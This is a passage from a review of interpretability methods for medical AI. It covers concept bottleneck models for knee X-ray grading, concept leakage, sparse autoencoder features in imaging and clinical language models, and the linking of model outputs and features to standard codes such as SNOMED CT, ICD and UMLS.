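The definition is also looser than it appears in the table. Kellgren and Lawrence listed the features and named the grades, but did not specify which features belong to which grade. Later authors did, in at least five different ways. Alarcón Perico and colleagues list seven studies of agreement between readers, with results from 0.33 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. (The studies used different statistics, so the comparison is rough.) Their own version defines each grade more precisely. For example, losing more than half the joint space is enough for grade 3. Six readers who applied it to 210 knees still reached only moderate agreement, averaging 0.51 to 0.56 depending on the part of the joint.

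### Findings first, then the grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. An ordinary network would go straight from the pixels to the grade. Theirs has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The image network *g* takes an X-ray *x* and outputs *ĉ*, a list of ten numbers. Each number scores one finding: bone spurs at four sites, sclerosis at the same four sites, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint. The grading network *f* computes the grade *ŷ* from these ten numbers alone, so the X-ray can affect the grade only through scores for findings that radiologists name.

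The ready-made vocabulary still required compromises. The researchers dropped eight of the 18 available findings, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them. Radiologists had recorded most findings only for patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. The researchers entered zero for everyone else, which treats unassessed findings as absent. The findings then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades and used a scale from 0 to 3.

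They trained the model in three ways:

- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the findings from X-rays, and *f* learns to compute the grade from the radiologists' own findings. The two networks meet only after training.
- In sequential training, *g* learns in the same way, but *f* then learns from the findings that *g* predicts, so it can adapt to typical mistakes.
- In joint training, both networks learn together and minimise a single loss:

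$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{grade}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{findings}}$$

The researchers choose λ, which sets how much an error in the findings counts compared with an error in the grade. At λ = 0, errors in the findings don't count, and the model is an ordinary network.

The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. The unit is one grade for grades and one standard deviation for findings.

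| Training | Error in grade | Error in findings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint (λ = 1) | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The grades were at least as accurate with the bottleneck as without it, and may have been slightly more accurate. The sequential version also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. An ordinary network doesn't produce scores for findings, so the last figure in the table comes from probes that Koh and colleagues trained on its internal representations. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck models, perhaps because a network that wasn't trained to identify bone spurs doesn't represent them in a form that is easy to read.

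The results for bird photographs were less favourable. The models used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to distinguish 200 species. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds and the independent model 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. But the bottleneck made the models somewhat less reliant on image backgrounds, a problem similar to the ruler problem. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 63%, while the joint and independent models' rose to 48%. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds during training and was less closely tied to any one background than a species was.

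### Correcting a finding

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact can change the bone spur score, and *f* will compute a new grade. She cannot do this with a probe, because a probe only reads the network.

To estimate how much such corrections would help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted findings with the recorded ones, starting with the findings whose replacement had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Replacing two of the ten reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, probably because its grading network had learned from radiologists' findings.

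These corrections were simulated, with no radiologist involved. The recorded findings mostly came from a single reader, so Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They say that showing this would take more careful human studies. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) also used a simulation, correcting every wrong concept in models for cancer imaging. This raised the AUROC for the diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The simulation assumes that somebody already knows which concepts are wrong, and finding them is much of the work.

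Researchers can also change concepts to find faults in the model rather than to help one patient. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) did this with ultrasound images and chest X-rays in *Beyond Explanation*. They used the changes to separate concepts that drive a prediction from those that only accompany it, checked the results with medical experts, and generated new examples for retraining. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

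Changing a score intervenes on the model, not on the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict the grade very well without causing osteoarthritis. Correcting the swelling score would then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

### When a score carries a hidden message

The bottleneck limits the grading network to ten numbers, but each number can carry information beyond the clinical finding it is named for. This is called concept leakage. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, in which the concept itself is wrong, leakage can occur even when the model predicts the finding correctly for every X-ray.

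Suppose that every knee in some group has a bone spur, and half also have a cyst, which is not on the list of findings. Suppose also that the knees with cysts are grade 3 and the others grade 2. The model has a single score for "spur", from 0 to 1, and the screen shows "spur present" whenever it is above 0.5. During joint training, the image network could learn to output 0.81 for a spur alone and 0.89 for a spur with a cyst. The grading network could then learn this rule:

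$$\text{grade} = 2 + 12.5 \times (\text{score} - 0.81)$$

The rule gives a grade of 2 for a score of 0.81 and 3 for a score of 0.89, so every grade is right. The screen also correctly shows "spur present" both times, but the radiologist has no way to see that the cyst determined the grade.

She also can't correct the model safely. Suppose she looks at a grade 2 knee, agrees with the model that there is a spur, and enters the true value, 1. The rule then gives a grade of 4.4, which is more than double the original and above the top of the scale.

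Training favors this arrangement. If the model outputs 1 for every spur, both kinds of knee get the same predicted grade, and the best single prediction, 2.5, has a squared error of 0.25. With the hidden code, the grade error is zero and the average squared error in the finding is 0.024, so with λ = 1 the total loss is about a tenth as large. A higher λ would help, but the model could keep the code by moving the two scores closer together, say to 0.98 and 0.99.

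*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious version. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the concepts don't include this. If the score for the tumour's appearance also carries clues about spread, a doctor who corrects that score may change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to what she saw.

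Several experiments show that leakage happens in practice. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes perhaps the simplest, in which a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", on pictures that contain neither digit. Neither concept is ever present, so both should be useless, yet graded scores were better than yes-or-no values at predicting whether a digit was odd or even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also used concepts that were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to around 0.5, the level of guessing, with yes-or-no values.

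Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts and an answer that is true if at least one of them is true. At λ = 1, the scores for one concept also reflected the other concept and the answer. At λ = 0.01, the scores for the concept resembled the answer more than the concept. Koh and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in their knee model. When they trained it with λ = 0.01 and then entered the true findings, its grades got slightly worse.

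Concepts can also have problems other than leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) applied interpretation methods to trained models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A score for bone spurs could be accurate and still depend on some other part of the X-ray.

### Remedies and measurements

The most direct remedy is to pass on only yes or no. In the cyst example, 0.81 and 0.89 would both become 1 and the code would disappear. So would the accuracy that depended on it, and the model would go back to guessing 2.5. The better repair is to add cysts to the list, if there are enough examples to learn from. (Koh and colleagues dropped cysts because there weren't.)

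Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage by definition if it uses yes-or-no concepts and its two parts learn independently. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the concepts take. Part of the disagreement may come from how the models learn. If the two parts train together, the image network could still pass along extra information through which cases it gets wrong, even with yes-or-no concepts.

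Some newer designs make the problem worse. Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector, which improves accuracy but can carry far more hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that they may be less interpretable than the original design for this reason. Other models add a bypass, a direct route from the image to the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a position paper, treats a bypass as another source of leakage. Koh and colleagues had pointed out that a radiologist cannot cleanly correct one finding in such a model, because the bypass may carry the same finding.

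*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that ordinary tests miss leakage because it does not lower accuracy. Researchers have therefore developed measures of the extra information. In the cyst example, the true value of "spur" gives 0 bits of information about the grade because it is the same for every knee, while the leaking score gives 1 bit because it separates two equally common grades. Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task score measures this kind of excess, and their interconcept score measures the excess information that concepts carry about one another. Both scores were good predictors of how models behaved when the researchers corrected the models' concepts.

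*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs. The concepts-task score was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the concepts also affect the answer. These figures come from a single training run per design, and much of the other evidence comes from artificial data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its own measure mainly on synthetic examples and largely left real datasets to future work.

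### Naming the features afterwards

A concept bottleneck needs experts to label every finding in advance. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked in the opposite order. They took two existing image networks, BiomedParse, which learned from biomedical images, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. They trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images, then asked a language model to name the resulting features. (Researchers name features of protein models in a similar way.)

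To find out how much information the features preserve, they described each image by its five most active features and used that description to search for similar images. They then measured how similar the results were to the original image according to the network's full representation. For BiomedParse, the five-feature search scored 0.954, compared with 0.976 when the search used all 1,536 numbers. Five features therefore kept 97.7% of the search quality for BiomedParse and 92.8% for DINOv3.

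These percentages are less impressive than they look. A single BiomedParse feature scored 0.93, which suggests that most images may be fairly similar by this measure. Similarity is also measured using the network's own representation, and a radiologist might disagree with the result. Ten features are also reported to recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC for recognising anatomy, but that means an AUROC of about 0.80 instead of 0.907, and random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would recover 55%.

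One control was a version of BiomedParse with random weights. In the best cases, sparse autoencoders could reconstruct its representations almost as well as those of the trained networks, but the features were poor at recognising anatomy, with an AUROC of at most 0.65. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

To name features, the researchers chose the 100 in each network whose top images were most consistent in the organs they showed. They gave MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, five varied images that strongly activated a feature, along with details such as scan type and patient age, and it wrote a description. A separate copy of MedGemma was then given the same images with five descriptions, four of them written for other features, and ranked the descriptions by fit. It put the right description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3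 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

This is weaker than an association test. The judge saw the images the description was written for, so the test could not show whether the feature also fires on images that don't fit the description. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, and "brain MRI" is easy to reject for a picture of an abdomen. The 100 features were also the most coherent of several thousand.

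Wesp and colleagues then used a text query to search for an axial (cross-sectional) abdominal CT of an elderly patient. A language model picked the features whose names matched the query. DINOv3 had three features for abdominal CT and returned the right kind of image. BiomedParse had no feature specific to abdominal CT, so the search combined features that mixed CT and MRI, and it returned chest images. Selecting by age remains unsolved for both networks. The test was a single query, and no radiologist checked the names or the results.

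The larger limitation for doctors is that the scans show only normal anatomy, with no disease. The features correspond to organs, scan types and viewing angles, which a radiologist can already see. It is unknown whether the same method would find something like a bone spur, and the probes on Koh and colleagues' ordinary network are a reason for caution.

### Do named findings help clinicians catch errors?

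A named finding is useful for safety if it helps a clinician notice that the model is wrong, which clinicians often fail to do. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed throat disease before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Clinicians switched to the model's answer in 24 of the 102 assessments where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

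Adding an explanation does not always help. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians like heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that led to a prediction. But heatmaps appeared to do little to stop clinicians from following wrong predictions, and may sometimes make those predictions more convincing.

Named findings might do better because a clinician can check each one against the image. In *RadPRISM* (2026), readers judged each of a model's findings on chest X-rays. On images from a public collection, they marked 98% of its answers about pacemakers as correct but only 77% of those about feeding tubes, and they rarely declined to judge. This shows that readers will reject individual findings, but not that they would then reject a wrong diagnosis.

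There seems to be no study that isolates this last step with clinicians. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that few studies of explainable models have involved clinicians at all, and those that come closest measured something else:

- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. The gain could come from catching errors or from trusting correct answers more.
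- *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* showed ten radiologists three kinds of explanation for lung cancer staging, including concepts. All three made them more willing to adopt the system, and they rated the explanations as useful for challenging its recommendations. These are opinions and not counts of errors caught.
- *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) let people with dermatological expertise edit the concepts of a model that was right on 70% of the study's images. It had no group that saw only the model's answer, so it cannot show what the concepts added.

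The last criticism comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own study design is much better suited to the question, though its 705 participants were members of the public. Each participant classified ten items, either emails as real or fraudulent, or sparrows as one of two species. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's answer, a third saw the answer and six concepts, and a fourth could also edit those concepts. The model was wrong on two of the ten items.

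When the model got an email wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Advocates of concept bottlenecks hope for this effect, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. With the sparrows, showing the concepts made no significant difference when the model was wrong.

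In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts but only 5% of the correct ones. They were also more accurate on the birds where they made a change (88%) than on the others (79%), but emails showed no such gain. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task feels hard and the concepts are easy to see. Bone spurs may be easier to see than "time pressure" in an email, although radiologists' disagreements over knees suggest that even bone spurs are not always obvious. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did, so simulations that correct every wrong finding are a best case.

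## Hospital records: linking a model's medical terms to standard codes

The knee model had to predict only ten findings, but hospital records can mention thousands of diseases, drugs, tests and procedures, often in abbreviations. The vocabularies that cover them contain millions of entries, so finding the right one is a task in itself. Most research on this task links codes to words, either in a doctor's note or in a language model's answer. Only a few recent papers try to link codes to a model's internal representations.

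### What the vocabularies are for

Hospitals use SNOMED CT to record clinical information in a form that different computer systems can share. It gives logical definitions of its concepts, as in this example from Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*:

$$\text{DisorderOfEndocrineSystem} \equiv \text{Disease} \sqcap \exists\,\text{FindingSite}.\text{StructureOfEndocrineSystem}$$

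The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "there is at least one". An endocrine disorder is therefore a disease located in some part of the endocrine system, the glands that release hormones. SNOMED CT places diabetes mellitus under both this concept and "disorder of glucose metabolism". A search for patients with endocrine disorders can therefore find people with diabetes even if nobody wrote "endocrine" in their records. The definition helps a computer sort diseases, but it contains no blood test or threshold that a doctor could use to diagnose one.

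After a hospital stay, a medical coder reads the notes and assigns codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Insurers use these codes to decide on payment, and health agencies use them to count diseases. The ninth revision, ICD-9, is a hierarchy of 21,116 entries on seven levels. For example, code 427.31 (atrial fibrillation) is under 427 (cardiac dysrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats), which is under 390–459 (diseases of the circulatory system).

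The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, links vocabularies to one another. According to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026), the late 2025 release has 3.49 million concepts with 17.39 million names. These come from 190 vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, ICD and the Gene Ontology. Each concept has an identifier that groups all the names with the same meaning. Each vocabulary keeps its own definitions and hierarchy, because UMLS does not merge its sources into a single consistent ontology.

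Researchers often use OMOP, a standard format for patient data, to pool records from many hospitals. It has one recommended vocabulary for each type of information, such as SNOMED CT for conditions and RxNorm for drugs, and every concept has an OMOP number.

### From a phrase to a code

Suppose a note reads "55-year-old man with CP since this morning". Entity linking turns "CP" into a code in four steps:

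1. **Detect the mention.** A program marks "CP" as a medical term. Here the context suggests chest pain, although in another note the same letters could mean cerebral palsy.
2. **Retrieve candidates.** An embedding model turns "chest pain" into a vector and compares it with the vectors for names in the vocabulary.
3. **Choose one.** A language model or a ranking program compares the best candidates with the sentence and picks the one that fits.
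4. **Check the identifier.** A program looks up the code to confirm that it exists and that its name matches the chosen concept.

The usual comparison in the second step is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose the embedding of "chest pain" is (0.8, 0.6), that of "thoracic pain" is (0.6, 0.8) and that of "leg pain" is (0, 1). (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.) "Chest pain" then has a similarity of 0.96 to "thoracic pain" and 0.6 to "leg pain", so "thoracic pain" ranks first. SapBERT, a widely used model, learned from pairs of UMLS synonyms to give different names for the same concept similar embeddings.

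The nearest standard term does not always mean the same thing as the original phrase. Dilworth and colleagues give the example of "cold-induced tingling in fingers", which has no exact match in SNOMED CT. The closest concept is the broader "paresthesia of finger", meaning tingling or numbness. They also examined 54,986 searches that people typed into a SNOMED CT browser over five days, and only 15.1% matched the wording of a term. Many of the others probably had a matching concept under a different name, which word matching alone would not find.

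Their solution is an embedding space in which general concepts sit near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The score for a phrase *q* and a candidate *D* is:

$$s(q, D) = -\big(d(q, D) + \lambda\,(\lVert D \rVert - \lVert q \rVert)\big)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the phrase and the candidate, ‖·‖ is the distance from the centre, and the researchers choose λ. The score is highest for a candidate that is close to the phrase and more general than it. On three test sets, this method found the right broader concepts more often than word matching or ordinary embeddings did.

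Embeddings can also do worse than plain word matching. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) hid a concept in a note and tried to recover it from the surrounding words. Word matching put the right concept in its top ten 33% of the time, compared with 17% for a simple embedding. The study had only 204 training notes for 5,317 concepts, and its embedding was much cruder than SapBERT, so the result is mainly evidence that rare concepts are hard to retrieve.

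Standard linkers make many mistakes. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the links that two linkers, MetaMap and scispaCy, made for 40 answer options in medical exam questions. MetaMap made 180 links, of which 36% were correct, and scispaCy made 122, of which 47% were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be clinically informative. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for every option, while scispaCy found none for four of the options.

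Zeng and colleagues also found that some question-answering systems hide these failures. The systems link the question and answer options to UMLS, then look for connections between the concepts. If they find no concept in the question, they insert serine, an amino acid, and if they find none in the answers, they insert ethanol.

To find out whether the real concepts helped, Zeng and colleagues retrained one of these systems, QA-GNN, with six versions of UMLS. Accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 38.7%. When the only concepts left were serine and ethanol, it was 37.4%. QA-GNN therefore fails this intervention test, because removing almost all the medical concepts barely changed its accuracy. A second system, GreaseLM, lost slightly more accuracy without its concepts. Both are older designs, but the result still matters to doctors because it shows that a list of valid codes beside an answer is not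 evidence that the codes affected it.

### Invented identifiers

Language models can also write codes from memory, but these are often wrong. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes the model look codes up instead. Given "CP", the model interprets this as chest pain, searches Athena (OMOP's online vocabulary service), and chooses concept 77670 from the results.

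They tested it on 48 drug names, with and without access to Athena, and looked for three kinds of failure:

| Result | With Athena | Without Athena |
|---|---|---|
| Real identifier with the matching name | 48 | 0 |
| No mapping found | 0 | 0 |
| Identifier does not exist | 0 | 5 |
| Identifier belongs to another concept | 0 | 43 |

The 43 mismatches are more dangerous than the five invented numbers, which a database would reject because they don't exist. A mismatched number is real, so the database would accept it, and the patient's record could then list the wrong drug. Comparing the number with its official name catches this error. The system ran on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may remember more codes. But the lookup added only about three seconds per term, so there is little reason to rely on any model's memory.

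A real identifier with the right name can still be a bad choice for the term. Ahn and colleagues therefore took 150 terms that experts had already mapped for a hospital system's working database, and asked two other experts to rate both those mappings and the system's. The system found an identifier for all 150 terms, while the earlier experts had found one for 142. On those 142, the raters judged 8.5% of the system's choices completely wrong, compared with 24.6% of the earlier experts' choices. They judged 70% of the system's choices optimal, compared with 64% of the experts'.

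So the lookup eliminated invented identifiers but not wrong ones. Perhaps more surprisingly, another expert rejected about a quarter of the human mappings, which were already in use. Each rater saw a different half of the terms, so the study cannot show whether the two would have agreed.

### Comparing a model's confusions with the experts' hierarchy

Some wrong codes are worse than others. Confusing atrial fibrillation with atrial flutter, another irregular heartbeat, is a smaller error than confusing it with sinusitis. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2024) uses an expert-written hierarchy to distinguish such errors. It adds up the probabilities that a model assigns to the entries under each broader heading. If the probability is spread across several entries but concentrated under one heading, the model's uncertainty fits the hierarchy.

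They measure uncertainty by entropy, *H* = −Σ *v* log *v*, where the *v* are the probabilities. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 bit when two options have half each. Their main measure, abstraction match, is the average drop in entropy from a lower level of the hierarchy to a higher one, over *N* cases:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(H_i^{\text{lower}} - H_i^{\text{higher}}\big)$$

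Suppose a model gives 60% to atrial fibrillation and 40% to atrial flutter. The entropy is 0.97 bits. Both codes come under "cardiac dysrhythmias", which gets 100%, so the entropy at that level is 0 and the match is 0.97. If the 40% had gone to sinusitis instead, the entropy would have been 0.97 at both levels and the match 0.

A second measure, concept co-confusion, finds pairs of concepts that the model mixes up. It compares the entropy of the pair's two probabilities with that of an even split, so a 60–40 pair scores 0.97 and a 90–10 pair scores 0.47. A high score for two concepts in distant parts of the hierarchy is worth investigating. The third measure, subgraph preference, counts how often the highest probability in one part of the hierarchy exceeds the highest in another. Researchers can use it to check whether a model gives specific answers higher probabilities than general ones.

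Boggust and colleagues tried the method on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 everyday classes. When the photograph showed a baby, boy, girl, man or woman, grouping those classes under "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty. Most mistakes were more serious, since only 18% came from cases where the network was sure of a single class or a single heading. Some of the mismatch came from the hierarchy, which has two groups of vehicles only because every group had to contain exactly five classes.

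In the medical part of the study, Boggust and colleagues applied the measures to ICD-9 codes that human coders, rather than a model, had given to 3,372 notes in MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. Co-confusion therefore showed which codes tended to appear in the same note, rather than which codes a model confused. Two medical coders and two people who oversee the use of ICD at national health organisations examined the results. They expected some pairs, such as hypertension with the group of codes that includes diabetes. They were concerned that catch-all codes, such as "other and unspecified anemias", appeared so often, because a good coder would usually ask the doctor for more detail. They also saw few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on these notes might do badly in a maternity clinic.

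Part of the problem was ICD-9, which offers a catch-all code for many diseases. The World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next revision, ICD-10. A model that reproduced the MIMIC-III codes perfectly would have learned both the coders' medical knowledge and their habit of choosing vague codes.

The method relies on a model's uncertainty, so it reveals very little about a confident model, whether the model is right or wrong, and this limitation matters in medicine.

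### Experts disagree about which codes count

A single code often won't find every patient with a condition, so a researcher looking for all patients with heart failure needs a list of every code that counts as evidence of it. In *CUICurate*, Blake, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked two clinicians to judge independently which UMLS codes belong on the lists for five conditions. They then settled the differences by consensus.

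| Condition | Codes on the final list | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic heart failure | 163 | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Fluid overload | 321 | 90.2% | 0.54 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 675 | 93.9% | 0.87 |
| Weak pumping by the heart's left ventricle | 287 | 94.5% | 0.76 |
| Poor mobility | 655 | 73.7% | 0.39 |

For fluid overload, the clinicians agreed on 90% of the codes, yet kappa was only about 0.5. The reason is that kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

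$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each clinician gives the same answer, say "exclude", for 88% of the codes. If they picked those codes at random, they would still agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of all the codes. That leaves 21 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. The clinicians achieved 11 of these, so kappa is about 0.54. For ischaemic stroke, a similar calculation from the published figures gives a chance agreement of only about 53%, so 94% agreement is a much better result there.

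Many of these disputes are as much about how the researcher will use the list as about medicine. People with motor neuron disease often have trouble walking, but the diagnosis alone doesn't show that a particular patient does. Whether its code belongs on a list for poor mobility depends on whether the researcher would rather miss some patients or wrongly include some. Blake and colleagues therefore divided the codes into definitive ones and ones that depend on context. Only 23 of the 321 codes for fluid overload were definitive.

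Following the hierarchy also misses some relevant codes, because they have no parent or child link to the main concept. Moving up to a broader concept brings in unsuitable codes. Clinicians who browsed UMLS by hand found only 30 codes for fluid overload.

Blake and colleagues got better results by using embeddings and the links in UMLS to retrieve about 750 candidate codes per condition, then having GPT-5 filter them. GPT-5 kept at least 95% of the definitive codes among the candidates, but only a third of all the relevant codes for fluid overload. Filtering and sorting one list cost less than a dollar, while a manual search takes a clinician one to two hours. This is a practical use of a language model if a clinician reviews the list and decides which codes belong on it.

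This kind of disagreement limits what any association test can show. If a model's feature matches one clinician's list for chronic heart failure but not the other's, the score depends on whose list the researchers used.

### New releases and inexact matches

Vocabularies also change. The National Library of Medicine updates UMLS twice a year, and in 2023 it retired some concepts as part of a restructuring. Of the 25 papers that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 21 did not name the release they used, and the other four each used a different one.

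Zeng and colleagues ran the same linker on the same exam questions, changing only the UMLS release. The average number of linked concepts per question rose from 57.7 with an early 2020 release to 71.8 with an early 2021 one. Each later release they tested changed the set of linked concepts for at least 99.4% of the questions. Two researchers could therefore run the same program on the same text and get different codes if they used different releases. Anyone who labels a model's feature with a code should also record the release, so that others can check the label later. A model that learned UMLS during training has a related problem, because its knowledge does not change when a new release comes out.

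Many links are also inexact. "Paresthesia of finger" correctly describes cold-induced tingling but omits the cold, which could matter for the diagnosis. If the record keeps only the code, the next doctor cannot recover that detail. A simple remedy is to store the type of match with the code. For example, *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) states how each term in a vocabulary for describing genetic studies relates to a UMLS concept, or records why no suitable concept was found.

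Inexact links can also make a good feature look bad. Suppose a feature fires on every mention of cold-induced tingling in the fingers and on nothing else. If researchers tested it against the code for "paresthesia of finger", it would have perfect precision but low recall, because it would miss tingling with other causes. Its F1 score would be poor, although it tracks a real and useful symptom. Researchers would need to examine precision and recall separately to notice that the feature is narrower than the code.

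### Reading codes from a model's activations

The methods so far work on text or on a model's outputs. A language model could write the right code after computing its answer from something else, so a correct code doesn't show that the model's internal representations correspond to the standard codes. Very little work has tested whether they do, and most of it dates from 2026.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They used eleven open language models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and hospital discharge summaries to which medical coders had assigned ICD-9 codes. Because they doubted that the models' representations were fine-grained enough to read individual codes, and because coders sometimes copy codes from earlier visits or add them for billing, they took only the main code for each summary and grouped these codes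 into 17 chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

For each chapter, the researchers looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best separated that chapter's summaries from the others, then tested it on summaries from other patients. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe using the whole representation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so a single feature sometimes did almost as well.

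Vaidyanathan and colleagues next checked what the features respond to, using the ten best for each chapter. All ten were active on full summaries from the right chapter, because the researchers had chosen them that way. In the Qwen models, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and 0.3 to 0.6 on summaries from a neighbouring chapter. Almost none were active on sentences about sport or food. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the patient's story and not just to the name of a disease. That may be right, but a bare diagnosis is also much shorter than a summary and lacks the usual headings, which could also explain why fewer features were active. The summaries from neighbouring chapters are a better control because they share the format.

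A version of the ruler problem could occur here, since summaries from a heart ward may share a template and a "circulatory" feature could partly respond to the template. When the researchers applied the features to questions written by patients, the Qwen features kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over guessing. Templates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though they could account for some of the loss.

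The researchers also tested the effect of adding a direction for each chapter to the model's representation. They computed each direction as the difference between the chapter's average feature activations and those of the other summaries. In a simulation of clinical use, adding the directions produced 1.1 to 2.3 extra correct diagnoses per 100 cases in the Qwen models. In a blinded comparison, clinicians' preferences matched the strength of the activations 76% of the time when the activations differed most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say no earlier work had both linked a language model's internal features to experts' diagnostic labels and tested how those features affect its clinical behaviour.

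These results are encouraging, but a chapter is a very broad category. The circulatory chapter includes both strokes and varicose veins, so a doctor could not choose a treatment knowing only the chapter.

A language model can label features with specific codes. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, studied models that read the notes of patients leaving intensive care and predict death within 30 days. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' representations and gave another language model the passages where each feature was most active. That model described the feature, judged whether it was clinically relevant or an artifact such as template text, and suggested search terms. It then had to choose ICD-10 codes from the search results. This guards against invented codes, much like the safeguard that Ahn and colleagues used, but in both systems the model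 can still choose a real code that doesn't fit the feature.

Mu and Chen then subtracted the artifact features from the representation and retrained the later layers. The retrained models predicted deaths better than the ordinary versions. For each patient, the method also estimates how much each remaining feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Ranking the features by these estimates gave almost the same order as removing them one at a time, with a correlation of 0.976 on 30 notes. A doctor could therefore get a fairly reliable account of which features mattered to the prediction, but the features' names and codes would be only as accurate as the language model's descriptions.

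Other work uses coarser categories or combines several kinds of data. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied a model that reads a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as tests and prescriptions. In one layer, 92.2% of features drew most of their activation from a single category, such as laboratory results or medications. The paper notes that this is a weaker result than finding features with a single meaning. *Glyph* (2026) combines features from scans, written reports and laboratory data into one list for each patient. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a language model has a feature that represents a single SNOMED CT concept, such as diabetes mellitus, and passes an intervention test.

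## Protein models: matching internal features to database annotations

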